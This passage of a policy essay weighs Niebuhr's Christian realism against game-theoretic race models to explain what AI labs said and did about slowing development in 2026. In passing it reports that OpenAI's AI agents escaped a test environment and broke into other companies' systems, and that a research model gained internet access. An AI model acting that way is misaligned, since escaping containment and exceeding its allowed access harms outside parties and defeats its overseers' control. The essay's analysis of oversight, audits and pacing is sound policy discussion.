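People accused of self-deception can return the accusation. A critic of the labs may enjoy the attention, a professor may resent industry salaries, and an executive who calls the danger exaggerated has products to sell. If accusers treat both confession and denial as proof, with denial the stronger proof, no evidence could count against the charge. Niebuhr sometimes came close to arguing this way. He wrote, "No nation has ever made a frank avowal of its real imperial motives", and a reader who accepts that will treat any modest statement of aims as a cover for something worse.

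The objection that self-deception can explain any outcome often succeeds when the charge is against a single person, because outsiders can rarely show that one executive would have reached a different conclusion with different interests. The charge becomes testable when it concerns a group and specifies beforehand what the bias should look like. In the experiments, the predicted bias was sometimes weak or absent. The bias about ranks vanished when the ranks carried no information about the person. The gap between plaintiffs and defendants mostly closed once they had listed the weaknesses in their own cases. Debaters' gifts to charity barely changed before the debate.

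A lab's staff may believe for bad reasons that their rival is reckless and still be right, so the way to find out is to examine the rival. Accusing them of bias also does little to correct it, since the bargainers who learned about the bias looked for it only in the other side. Asking a lab to publish the strongest case against its own safety plan would probably do more good than telling it that it is deceiving itself.

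Researchers could measure the bias without settling who is right. They could ask staff at many pairs of rival labs how likely independent inspectors would be to rate their own lab the safer of the two. In any one pair, both sides might reasonably answer 70 per cent, because each knows more about its own safeguards. Over many pairs, the answers should average 50 per cent, since only one lab in each pair can be rated safer. An average of 70 would mean that people overrate their own labs by 20 points. Because there are only a few leading labs, the researchers would have to ask about many safeguards instead of many pairs.

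Critics could test themselves in a similar way by forecasting how many serious incidents each lab will have in the coming year. If they consistently predicted too many for the labs they disliked and did not adjust after a quiet year, they would have the same fault they see in the labs.

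## What AI companies said and did about slowing down in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a slower pace if everyone joined in. Amodei thought rival countries were the main obstacle. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would mostly be between him and Hassabis, and they could work something out.

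Their offer to slow down fits an assurance game, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too. Such a lab would still prefer a binding agreement to a race, and it risks nothing by making the offer if it expects nobody to accept. The two games would lead a lab to act differently if its rivals slowed down and nothing forced it to follow, but nobody at Davos faced that choice.

Later that month Amodei published a bleak essay on AI's dangers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the technology "such a glittering prize" that civilization would struggle to restrain it at all, and said it could earn trillions of dollars a year. A game theorist can read this as a claim about payoffs. Niebuhr would have agreed that the prize was tempting, and then asked whether the people closest to it could judge it soberly.

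### Safety promises with conditions

The companies had already attached similar conditions to their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities each company tests for and the safeguards it promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, because these measures do society little good if only one company takes them. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely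 enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could drop out of that level if a rival released an equally dangerous one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 had a similar clause. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

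Kaplan's reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever player deploys. It may be correct, but each company judges for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to release it from its promise. A lab with five careful rivals and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging each one careless would find at least one excuse to relax 41 per cent of the time. Moral pride, in Niebuhr's sense, would raise that figure. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the careless developer at least limits the decline, since labs that followed it could fall toward the standards of their worst competitor but not below them.

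Anthropic's new condition creates a different problem. In most of the race models, a leader has room to slow down, so promising to delay when ahead makes sense as a strategy. But the founders of the imaginary lab Tiller never felt far enough ahead, and leaders like them could keep the promise without ever delaying.

AI companies often change their safety frameworks. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, the company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

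### From an option to a petition

On June 4, researchers at Anthropic's research arm argued that the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI (*Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes*, 2026). Axios described Anthropic as the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The company disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code.

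That month, Amodei asked the government for something more modest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. He wrote that AI might soon look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, which would justify tougher measures. He did not want to propose those measures yet, but he did so three months later.

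Between the two essays, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request that the US government support tools for slowing AI development, came out a week later. It had 1,134 signatories by the end of its first day, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day it had 1,224, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces many of their comments.

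Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count, based on LinkedIn's staff figures, that 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. He found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously missing. A critic could point out that support was highest at Anthropic, which would gain from freezing the race while it was ahead. But Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, so its share could still be highest if everyone who signed was thinking only of the danger. A survey of the same employees before they joined would help to separate the two explanations.

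Geoff Penington of OpenAI described a conflict between his job and his judgment. He wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He did not say that he had stopped looking for them. Someone in his position could be Niebuhr's decent member of a selfish group, or a person who correctly sees that a colleague would find the same improvement a week later.

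Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but it did not call for anyone to slow down, so endorsing it required little of them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause", only the possibility of one. The same article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), reports experts' view that labs want neutral, government-backed rules because no company can credibly slow down alone. A lab in either game would want such rules, so the endorsements do little to show which game the labs are playing.

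Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought the statement decent but too soft. He suspected that the public would take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it was right, because blunter wording would have attracted fewer names. This fairly innocent form of strategic communication leaves readers unable to tell from the text how much danger any one signatory expects, and a signatory might privately put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent or at 90.

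### OpenAI stops training

Besides signing, OpenAI paused some of its own work. Altman said in July that the break-in had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

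These pauses conflict with the simplest version of each account. In the first payoff table, haste is always the better choice, so a lab should never stop alone. A group that cared only about its own advantage shouldn't stop either, if stopping could let rivals overtake it.

Game theorists can easily reply that the table leaves out accidents that hurt the lab itself. A model that attacks outsiders can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. If these harms lower the expected payoff from haste by 1.5 points, haste yields 2.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a hasty one, while care still yields 3 and 0. The lab should then pause until it has fixed the fault, whatever its rivals do. This predicts short pauses that end with a repair, which fits OpenAI's pauses. A pause to let society or other labs' safety research catch up would be harder to explain by harm to the lab itself.

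The September pause also cost little. If a year of progress raises profits by 5 per cent, the invented rate used for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, eleven days of progress raise them by about 0.15 per cent. OpenAI kept selling its products, and on September 29, with training still stopped, it launched a range of new ones at its developer conference. Niebuhr expected groups to make real concessions to conscience as long as their position was safe, so a pause of this size is consistent with Christian realism.

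OpenAI's July pause may not have been entirely voluntary, because the company had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July episode might have crossed that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed it. If the episode did cross it, OpenAI was fulfilling its pledge rather than making a concession to the rest of the industry.

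During the September pause, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story appeared midway through Altman's speech at the conference. Niebuhr thought groups find it hard to hear their own critics, and Bénabou explained why colleagues may prefer not to hear them. The report alone doesn't show that these executives were deceiving themselves, because managers receive many warnings and have to ignore some. Showing that would require knowing how credible the warnings looked at the time and how the executives handled warnings that threatened no product.

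The government imposed some of the year's delays, so those delays are not evidence that the companies slowed down out of conscience. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of one of its own.

### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

In September Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models across the industry. He said he had changed his mind partly because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The break-in by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

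His plan has three steps, each needing more cooperation than the one before. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This order makes sense in an assurance game, because a lab that lets outsiders watch it gives its rivals a reason to expect it to be careful, and it loses little if they do not respond.

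When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. The models were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he argued that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. A sceptic might add that Anthropic stood to lose from a freeze in 2023 because it was a small company trying to catch up. Both points can be true, but if self-interest alone had changed his mind, his view should have changed when Anthropic's position did, even without the acceleration or the break-in. All three events happened within a few months of each other, so the explanations are hard to separate.

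One passage by Amodei counts against Niebuhr. If people judge rivals more harshly than themselves, Amodei should have treated the break-in as a sign of OpenAI's character, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar incidents, although he called them less severe, and asked every company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. Bénabou's model, extended to races, predicts something like this, since one lab's public admission should make bad news easier for others to accept.

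Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both responded favorably. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping and warned against concentrating AI power among a few entities.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page Accord commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing". According to Basu, these include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists the companies' internal controls. The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". It is voluntary and has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".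 *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The signatories disagreed about what signing the Accord meant. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Each was repeating what he had wanted beforehand. A company that broke the Accord would damage only its reputation, so signing is weak evidence that it would keep to a pact that hurt its interests. In an assurance game, the Accord can only raise each company's expectation that the others will cooperate, and for that the companies would need to see one another complying.

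### What outsiders are allowed to see

Meanwhile, Anthropic was publishing more about its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. The company expected its own numbers to change if the industry coordinated on pacing. This is another conditional offer, but an unusually useful one because outsiders could later check whether the numbers had changed.

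METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked more closely at Anthropic in October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

That may well be true, and it shows a problem with any monitoring scheme. The facts that would best assure OpenAI that Anthropic was keeping its word might also help OpenAI catch up. They might embarrass Anthropic too, and someone who sees only the redacted version can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions. As a partial remedy, METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. A better remedy would be a second evaluator, chosen by the rivals and bound to secrecy, who read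 everything and reported only whether the redactions had hidden bad news.

### A limit on what?

In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published his company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among eight words. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared metric. Each lab would promise not to pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

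Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this a general principle on November 30, when they argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, labs could loosen the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but would have to prove their safeguards before each step. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to say the same.

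Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that labs can move whenever they feel confident restrains only labs that doubt themselves, and Niebuhr thought such doubt was rare. But a fixed limit would make little sense if safety improved. The important question is who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and leaving that decision to an outsider would answer much of the objection.

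On December 4, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. He also argued that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which the measure does not capture. A similar shift happened in the missile race, when the United States stopped adding long-range land-based missiles but later armed about half of them with several warheads each.

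The exchange was the closest any company came in 2026 to answering a rival's restraint. Labs rarely publish these curves, and Anthropic followed OpenAI within two weeks although nothing obliged it to. Players in an assurance game would begin this way, but so would players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if each expected to gain from the other's later disclosures. However, neither company slowed down, and publishing a curve of past results concedes less than changing plans would.

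### Whose interests do the proposals serve?

Many critics think the companies' words and actions on slowing down serve their business interests. Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But he described the September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", and predicted that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He also thought Amodei could not be very worried if he was unwilling to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf's main charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. He argued that Amodei wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors.

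Some of the evidence supports Karpf. Anthropic had already dropped one inconvenient promise in February. Karpf also doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, since they would either earn salaries from the industry's backers or look for better-paid jobs in the company. He pointed out that bank supervisors can do their work because the law puts them in the banks. He quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's control over what METR could publish in November is a fair example of the problem.

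The argument about burdening competitors is weaker. If proper safety testing costs any company 10, and Anthropic already spends 8 while its rivals spend nothing, a law requiring everyone to spend 10 would cost Anthropic 2 more and each rival 10 more. The law would put them level by removing the disadvantage of 8 that Anthropic had before. A conscientious lab and a scheming one would both support such a law, so telling them apart requires looking at rules that would add at least as much to Anthropic's costs as to its rivals'.

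Amodei has since argued that states should be free in most areas to pass stronger AI laws than the federal government, and that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026). A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want one weak law and a shield from liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed with both of Amodei's positions but was less impressed by his claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission. He thought the company sometimes did the right thing at a cost and sometimes did not.

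Amodei also gives a positive reason for a careful company to stay at the front, which he calls the Race to the Top. When people choose to work for Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, this raises the reward for care. If good recruits were worth more than one point to a careful lab, and none went to a hasty one, care would become the better choice in both columns. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic is racing for both safety and superintelligence, and that its example draws rivals into both races.

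### The same questions for OpenAI and for the critics

Karpf's test about stock market listings should also apply to OpenAI. Altman said in September that the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". By that standard he showed more concern than Amodei, though Karpf had written a few days earlier that Altman, unlike Amodei, could not be said to believe his own words. But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not leave it short of money. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Securities law gives companies a reason to list every risk, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity.

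The two companies' proposals also suit their competitive positions, though neither company has emphasized this. Amodei wants to limit how fast AI advances, while OpenAI wants to limit the level it reaches. Suppose a leader is at 100 and its rival at 90. If a rule lets each advance 10 points a year, the leader stays 10 points ahead. If a rule forbids both to pass 105 until safeguards are ready, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. Karpf described Anthropic in September as beating OpenAI at its own game. If he was right, each company was recommending the type of limit that would hurt its position less. This is an inference from the proposals, not evidence of a motive, and both types could be good policy. Amodei did write that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader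 has to give up its lead before the two firms can pace together.

A limit on pretraining loss would favor whichever company gets the most from reinforcement learning, so Kaplan's objection to such a limit could help or hurt Anthropic. The published curves don't show which, because they leave out reinforcement learning.

Critics have interests too. A writer who regularly dissects executives' essays can publish an exposé more easily than an endorsement, and an organization that has warned of extinction for years has a reputation to defend. Karpf nevertheless granted that Amodei was sincere, even though his own argument did not require it, and Soares praised parts of a statement he thought evasive. Those concessions make their other judgments more credible, just as Amodei's admission about Anthropic's incidents makes his more credible. The interests of investors and officials who reject any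 slowdown deserve the same scrutiny, especially since Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI.

### How much one year can prove

Most of what the companies did in 2026 was about equally likely under the game-theoretic and collective egoism accounts. If a calculating lab had an 80 per cent chance of pausing briefly after a serious incident, and a proud and self-deceived lab had a 60 per cent chance, then OpenAI's decision to pause multiplies the odds in favor of the game-theoretic account by only 1.33. These percentages are guesses, but it is hard to defend figures that would make the ratio large. Public statements are even weaker evidence, because people moved by the facts, strategy or a convenient belief could all have written them.

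The six companies are also not independent cases. They hire from the same small pool of researchers, answer to the same government and reacted to the same incidents, so their agreement in September may have had a single cause. No leading lab stopped for a long time in 2026 while its own systems were working and its rivals were continuing. Anthropic came closest when it decided to postpone its next big training run by at least six weeks, but that is a short delay, and a company could present a delay it needed anyway as restraint.

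The November and December proposals could produce a better test. If the labs adopt a common limit, one of them will reach it first and have to decide whether to wait while the others catch up.

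## Remedies: conscience, balanced power, fewer competitors or a binding rule

A lab that reached an agreed limit before its rivals might wait because its leaders thought waiting was right, or because continuing would leave the lab worse off. Niebuhr considered conscience a real but weak motive, so he wanted other people's power to reinforce it. Game theorists usually take a lab's motives as given and look for ways to change the contest, such as having fewer labs, making labs pay for any damage they cause, or adopting a rule that binds everyone. Both would use coercion, but they disagree about how many labs there should be and who should be trusted to coerce them.

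### Conscience with power behind it

Niebuhr wrote in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* that the excessive selfishness of communities "can be checked only by competing assertions of interest" (quoted in Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist*). He added that these assertions work only if people combine coercion with moral and rational persuasion. On this view, persuasion matters because a powerful group whose members feel some guilt will probably give way sooner than one whose members feel none.

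Niebuhr developed the idea in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), based on lectures he gave at Stanford while the Allies were planning the postwar world. The children of darkness are cynics who recognize no law beyond their own interest, while the children of light believe in a higher law but underestimate the power of self-interest, including their own. Niebuhr wanted the children of light to learn some of the cynics' shrewdness and to pursue justice partly by "deflecting, beguiling and harnessing residual self-interest", much as an economist might do with a fine.

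Many realists hoped only for a balance of power, in which no nation is strong enough to dominate the rest. Niebuhr called this "a kind of managed anarchy" and expected the management to fail eventually, because no country is ever quite satisfied with its position and the others see any attempt to improve it as a threat. He wanted an authority above the rivals and thought only the combined strength of the great powers could provide one. But he warned that an unchecked alliance among them would become an intolerable empire, so people had to work on restraining the new authority while still creating it. Law & Liberty points out that, despite his criticisms, he still relied a good deal on balancing power.

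Niebuhr also thought that outside checks would fail if the powerful felt no restraint of their own, and that this restraint depended on criticism. He expected the Soviet Union to find it harder than Britain or the United States, because it assumed its own innocence as a matter of creed and lacked democratic institutions through which "sensitive minorities" could act as the nation's conscience. But he thought no modern nation found humility easy. He warned that the self-interest people need to deflect is often their own, and that idealists who think they are above the conflict have it too. He believed that the necessary humility came only from religion. A secular reader can still accept the practical advice to assume that one's own motives are partly selfish and to protect the people who point this out.

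Applied to AI, this advice suggests a government that is stronger than any lab but that courts and voters can restrain, along with secure jobs for employees who object. This is an inference from what he wrote about nations.

### Fewer firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

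They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but it races anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the winner and that a catastrophe costs every firm 20, whoever causes it. If four firms race and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, reaching AGI first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If a fifth firm joins and the chance rises to 35 per cent, reaching it first is worth −0.5. But letting a rival reach it first is worth −7, so all five keep racing, as the players do in Tan's model.

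The critical number matters for limits on computing power, which many people propose to slow AI down. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on its danger reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with two labs but safer in one with ten. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In some circumstances, the model also supports the case for a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because private firms would respond by being more careful.

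### A rule for everyone

Gan estimates how much a common rule could achieve. In the model, three labs go through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable.

| | Share spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
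|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rows differ in how much safety the labs demand in return for a month's delay. Under a common rule, delay changes nobody's chance of winning, so its only cost is that the labs get their money later. At Gan's discount rate, a month is worth waiting if it removes 0.25 points of hazard, where a point is roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A lab that chooses alone considers only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it demands three times as much, or 0.75 points. It would also fall behind in the contest for the prize, and it demands another 7.5 points for that. Gan's general formula for the hazard that a month must remove is

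*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 points, 33 times what the common rule demands.

Gan's common rule would maximize the labs' joint profit and gives no weight to anyone else's life. Three selfish labs that could bind one another would therefore choose to slow down almost to a halt. This seriously challenges Niebuhr, because it suggests that the labs could remove most of the danger without becoming any more moral.

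The figures depend heavily on assumptions, however. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and then sets *κ* to make that their best choice. So the speed of the race is an input, and only the 69 months is a result. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months even under the rule, that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and that safety research reliably reduces the hazard. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down. If the chance of catastrophe were 25 per cent instead of 75, the rule would still reduce it to about 4 per cent, but the gain would be much smaller.

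### What one careful lab can do

If only one of Gan's labs keeps to the common rule, its rivals reduce their capability share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement if the rule bound every lab. Rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small cut, depending on the size of the prize, but at the size Gan assumes they do neither. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

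The model's formulas can be used to estimate how unselfish a lab would have to be to stop alone, though Gan does not calculate this. If one lab stops, its chance of winning falls from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. Its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because everyone is more likely to survive, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. The lab would accept this loss if *w*, the weight it gives to each rival's result, were more than about one tenth. It would probably need a higher *w* if the danger were smaller.

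So even a little concern for others is enough to justify stopping, even without counting the public. If labs said they believed the danger was 75 per cent but still raced, this would suggest that they cared very little about anyone else or did not really believe the number. But if only one lab stops out of conscience, the world still faces a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe, so Niebuhr was right to want something stronger.

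### Why promises are not enough

Niebuhr and the game theorists agree that voluntary pledges are weak. Labs would not keep a pledge to follow Gan's common rule, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves every lab free to choose its own speed.

The Accord's audits could still reduce the danger by making labs devote more computing power to safety. If the audits raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would take computing power from their customers to increase their capability share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent, which compulsory audits alone would not achieve.

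This conclusion applies to the Accord as the companies signed it. An auditor that could hold back a model would constrain speed as well as safety, and Amodei's June proposal would have given the government that power. Gan's model also does not measure how well the audits would work.

Niebuhr had a different reason for distrusting promises. He mocked idealists for their "touching faith in the power of a formula", and thought that nations often sincerely want to do what they ought to do and still fail. He quoted Saint Paul, who wrote that he could will what was good but not perform it. A lab in Gan's model breaks its promise because it gains by breaking it, so a large enough penalty solves the problem. A nation as Niebuhr describes it may break a promise that it would do better to keep, because pride stops it at the last moment. It needs both a penalty and critics who notice when it first makes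 excuses.

### Making labs pay for damage

Courts could also change the payoffs by making companies pay for the harm they cause. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI now or test it for longer. Each firm receives only part of the benefit of its AI, because customers get the rest. The paper shows that a firm should therefore pay for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the damage. If it paid for all of it, it would be too reluctant to release useful products.

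Liability of this kind would not stop a race, because it covers the harm firms do to the public but not the harm they do to each other. The firm that releases first would still win the larger market. Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce the advantage of being first and make the firms' technologies less similar. When technologies are similar, a firm whose AI is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it faces a stronger competitor and has more reason to release first. Where governments cannot change these things, or where firms rush mainly because they fear missing out, Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may be necessary.

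Tan argues that liability could help prevent extinction, even though nobody would be left to sue afterwards. The argument is that the failures that would kill everyone have the same cause as lesser failures that a company would survive and have to pay for, so a lab that avoids the lesser failures also reduces the chance of the greater one. This works only if companies cannot tell in advance which failures will be small enough to end up in court.

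### One lab or several?

Race models often favor mergers. In Gan's formula, a single lab has no rival to beat and bears all the hazard it creates, so with *N* = 1 it demands only 0.25 points for a month's delay and behaves exactly as three labs would under the common rule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. Niebuhr would have been alarmed by one company having AI that surpasses every human scientist, with no equal to restrain it. In the foreword to his 1944 book, he called uncontrolled power the greatest source of injustice.

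This disagreement arises because the two sides define disaster differently. In the models, a disaster is an accident, and any lab's success is a good result. The models have no term for what the winner does with its power, which was the danger that most worried Niebuhr. He had no theory of how the number of rivals affects the chance of an accident.

A rough calculation can combine the two dangers. Suppose that an abuse of power would be as bad as a catastrophe, that three labs would prevent one another from committing it, and that a single lab might commit it if no catastrophe happened first. With Gan's main figures, merging the labs would be a mistake only if the single lab were more than 73 per cent likely to abuse its power. With the lower figure of 25 per cent for the danger of racing, the threshold falls to 22 per cent. The more likely one thinks accidents are, therefore, the stronger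 the case for accepting concentration over Niebuhr's balance of power.

Gan's results also suggest that nobody has to trust a monopoly to get the same safety, because a common rule makes three labs as safe as one. But whoever enforces the rule would need power over all three.

### What should labs reveal?

The models seem to contradict each other about openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know more about their own and each other's capabilities often take more risks. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace of the common rule. Niebuhr wanted powerful groups to face informed criticism.

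The two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and his colleagues let teams learn how capable they and their rivals are, but not how to copy one another, so a team that is slightly behind can still win by cutting safety. Gan assumes that labs share their discoveries, so they advance together and none can get ahead. If one of three labs works harder, all three arrive earlier and face more danger. That lab bears all of that danger but wins no extra share of the prize, so it has the same reasons for caution as the whole industry.

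Gan's result requires every lab to publish everything immediately. If labs publish after a delay, each has a head start until then, which restores part of the reason to race. Keeping some research private does the same. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would see the published findings. Partial openness might therefore have the drawbacks of both openness and secrecy, by helping weaker labs catch up while leaving every lab a reason to race. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it might speed up other developers. It could have been right about that evidence even if full openness would slow the whole industry.

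The critics Niebuhr had in mind would need to know which tests a lab skipped, what its systems did wrong and who objected. They would not need the rankings or the recipes, so labs could publish much of what critics need without helping a rival, though some test results inevitably show how capable a model is. Publishing these facts would do little by itself. Niebuhr valued criticism in democracies because critics there could organize against the people in power. A critic of an AI lab would need an employer, court or legislature willing to act on what they said.

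### Who restrains the enforcer?

A common rule written by the labs themselves would serve their interests. The rule that maximizes their joint profit leaves out losses to the public, which could make it too weak, and customers' gains from better AI, which could make it too strict. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break competition law. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and suggests treating agreements about safety and pace differently from agreements about prices.

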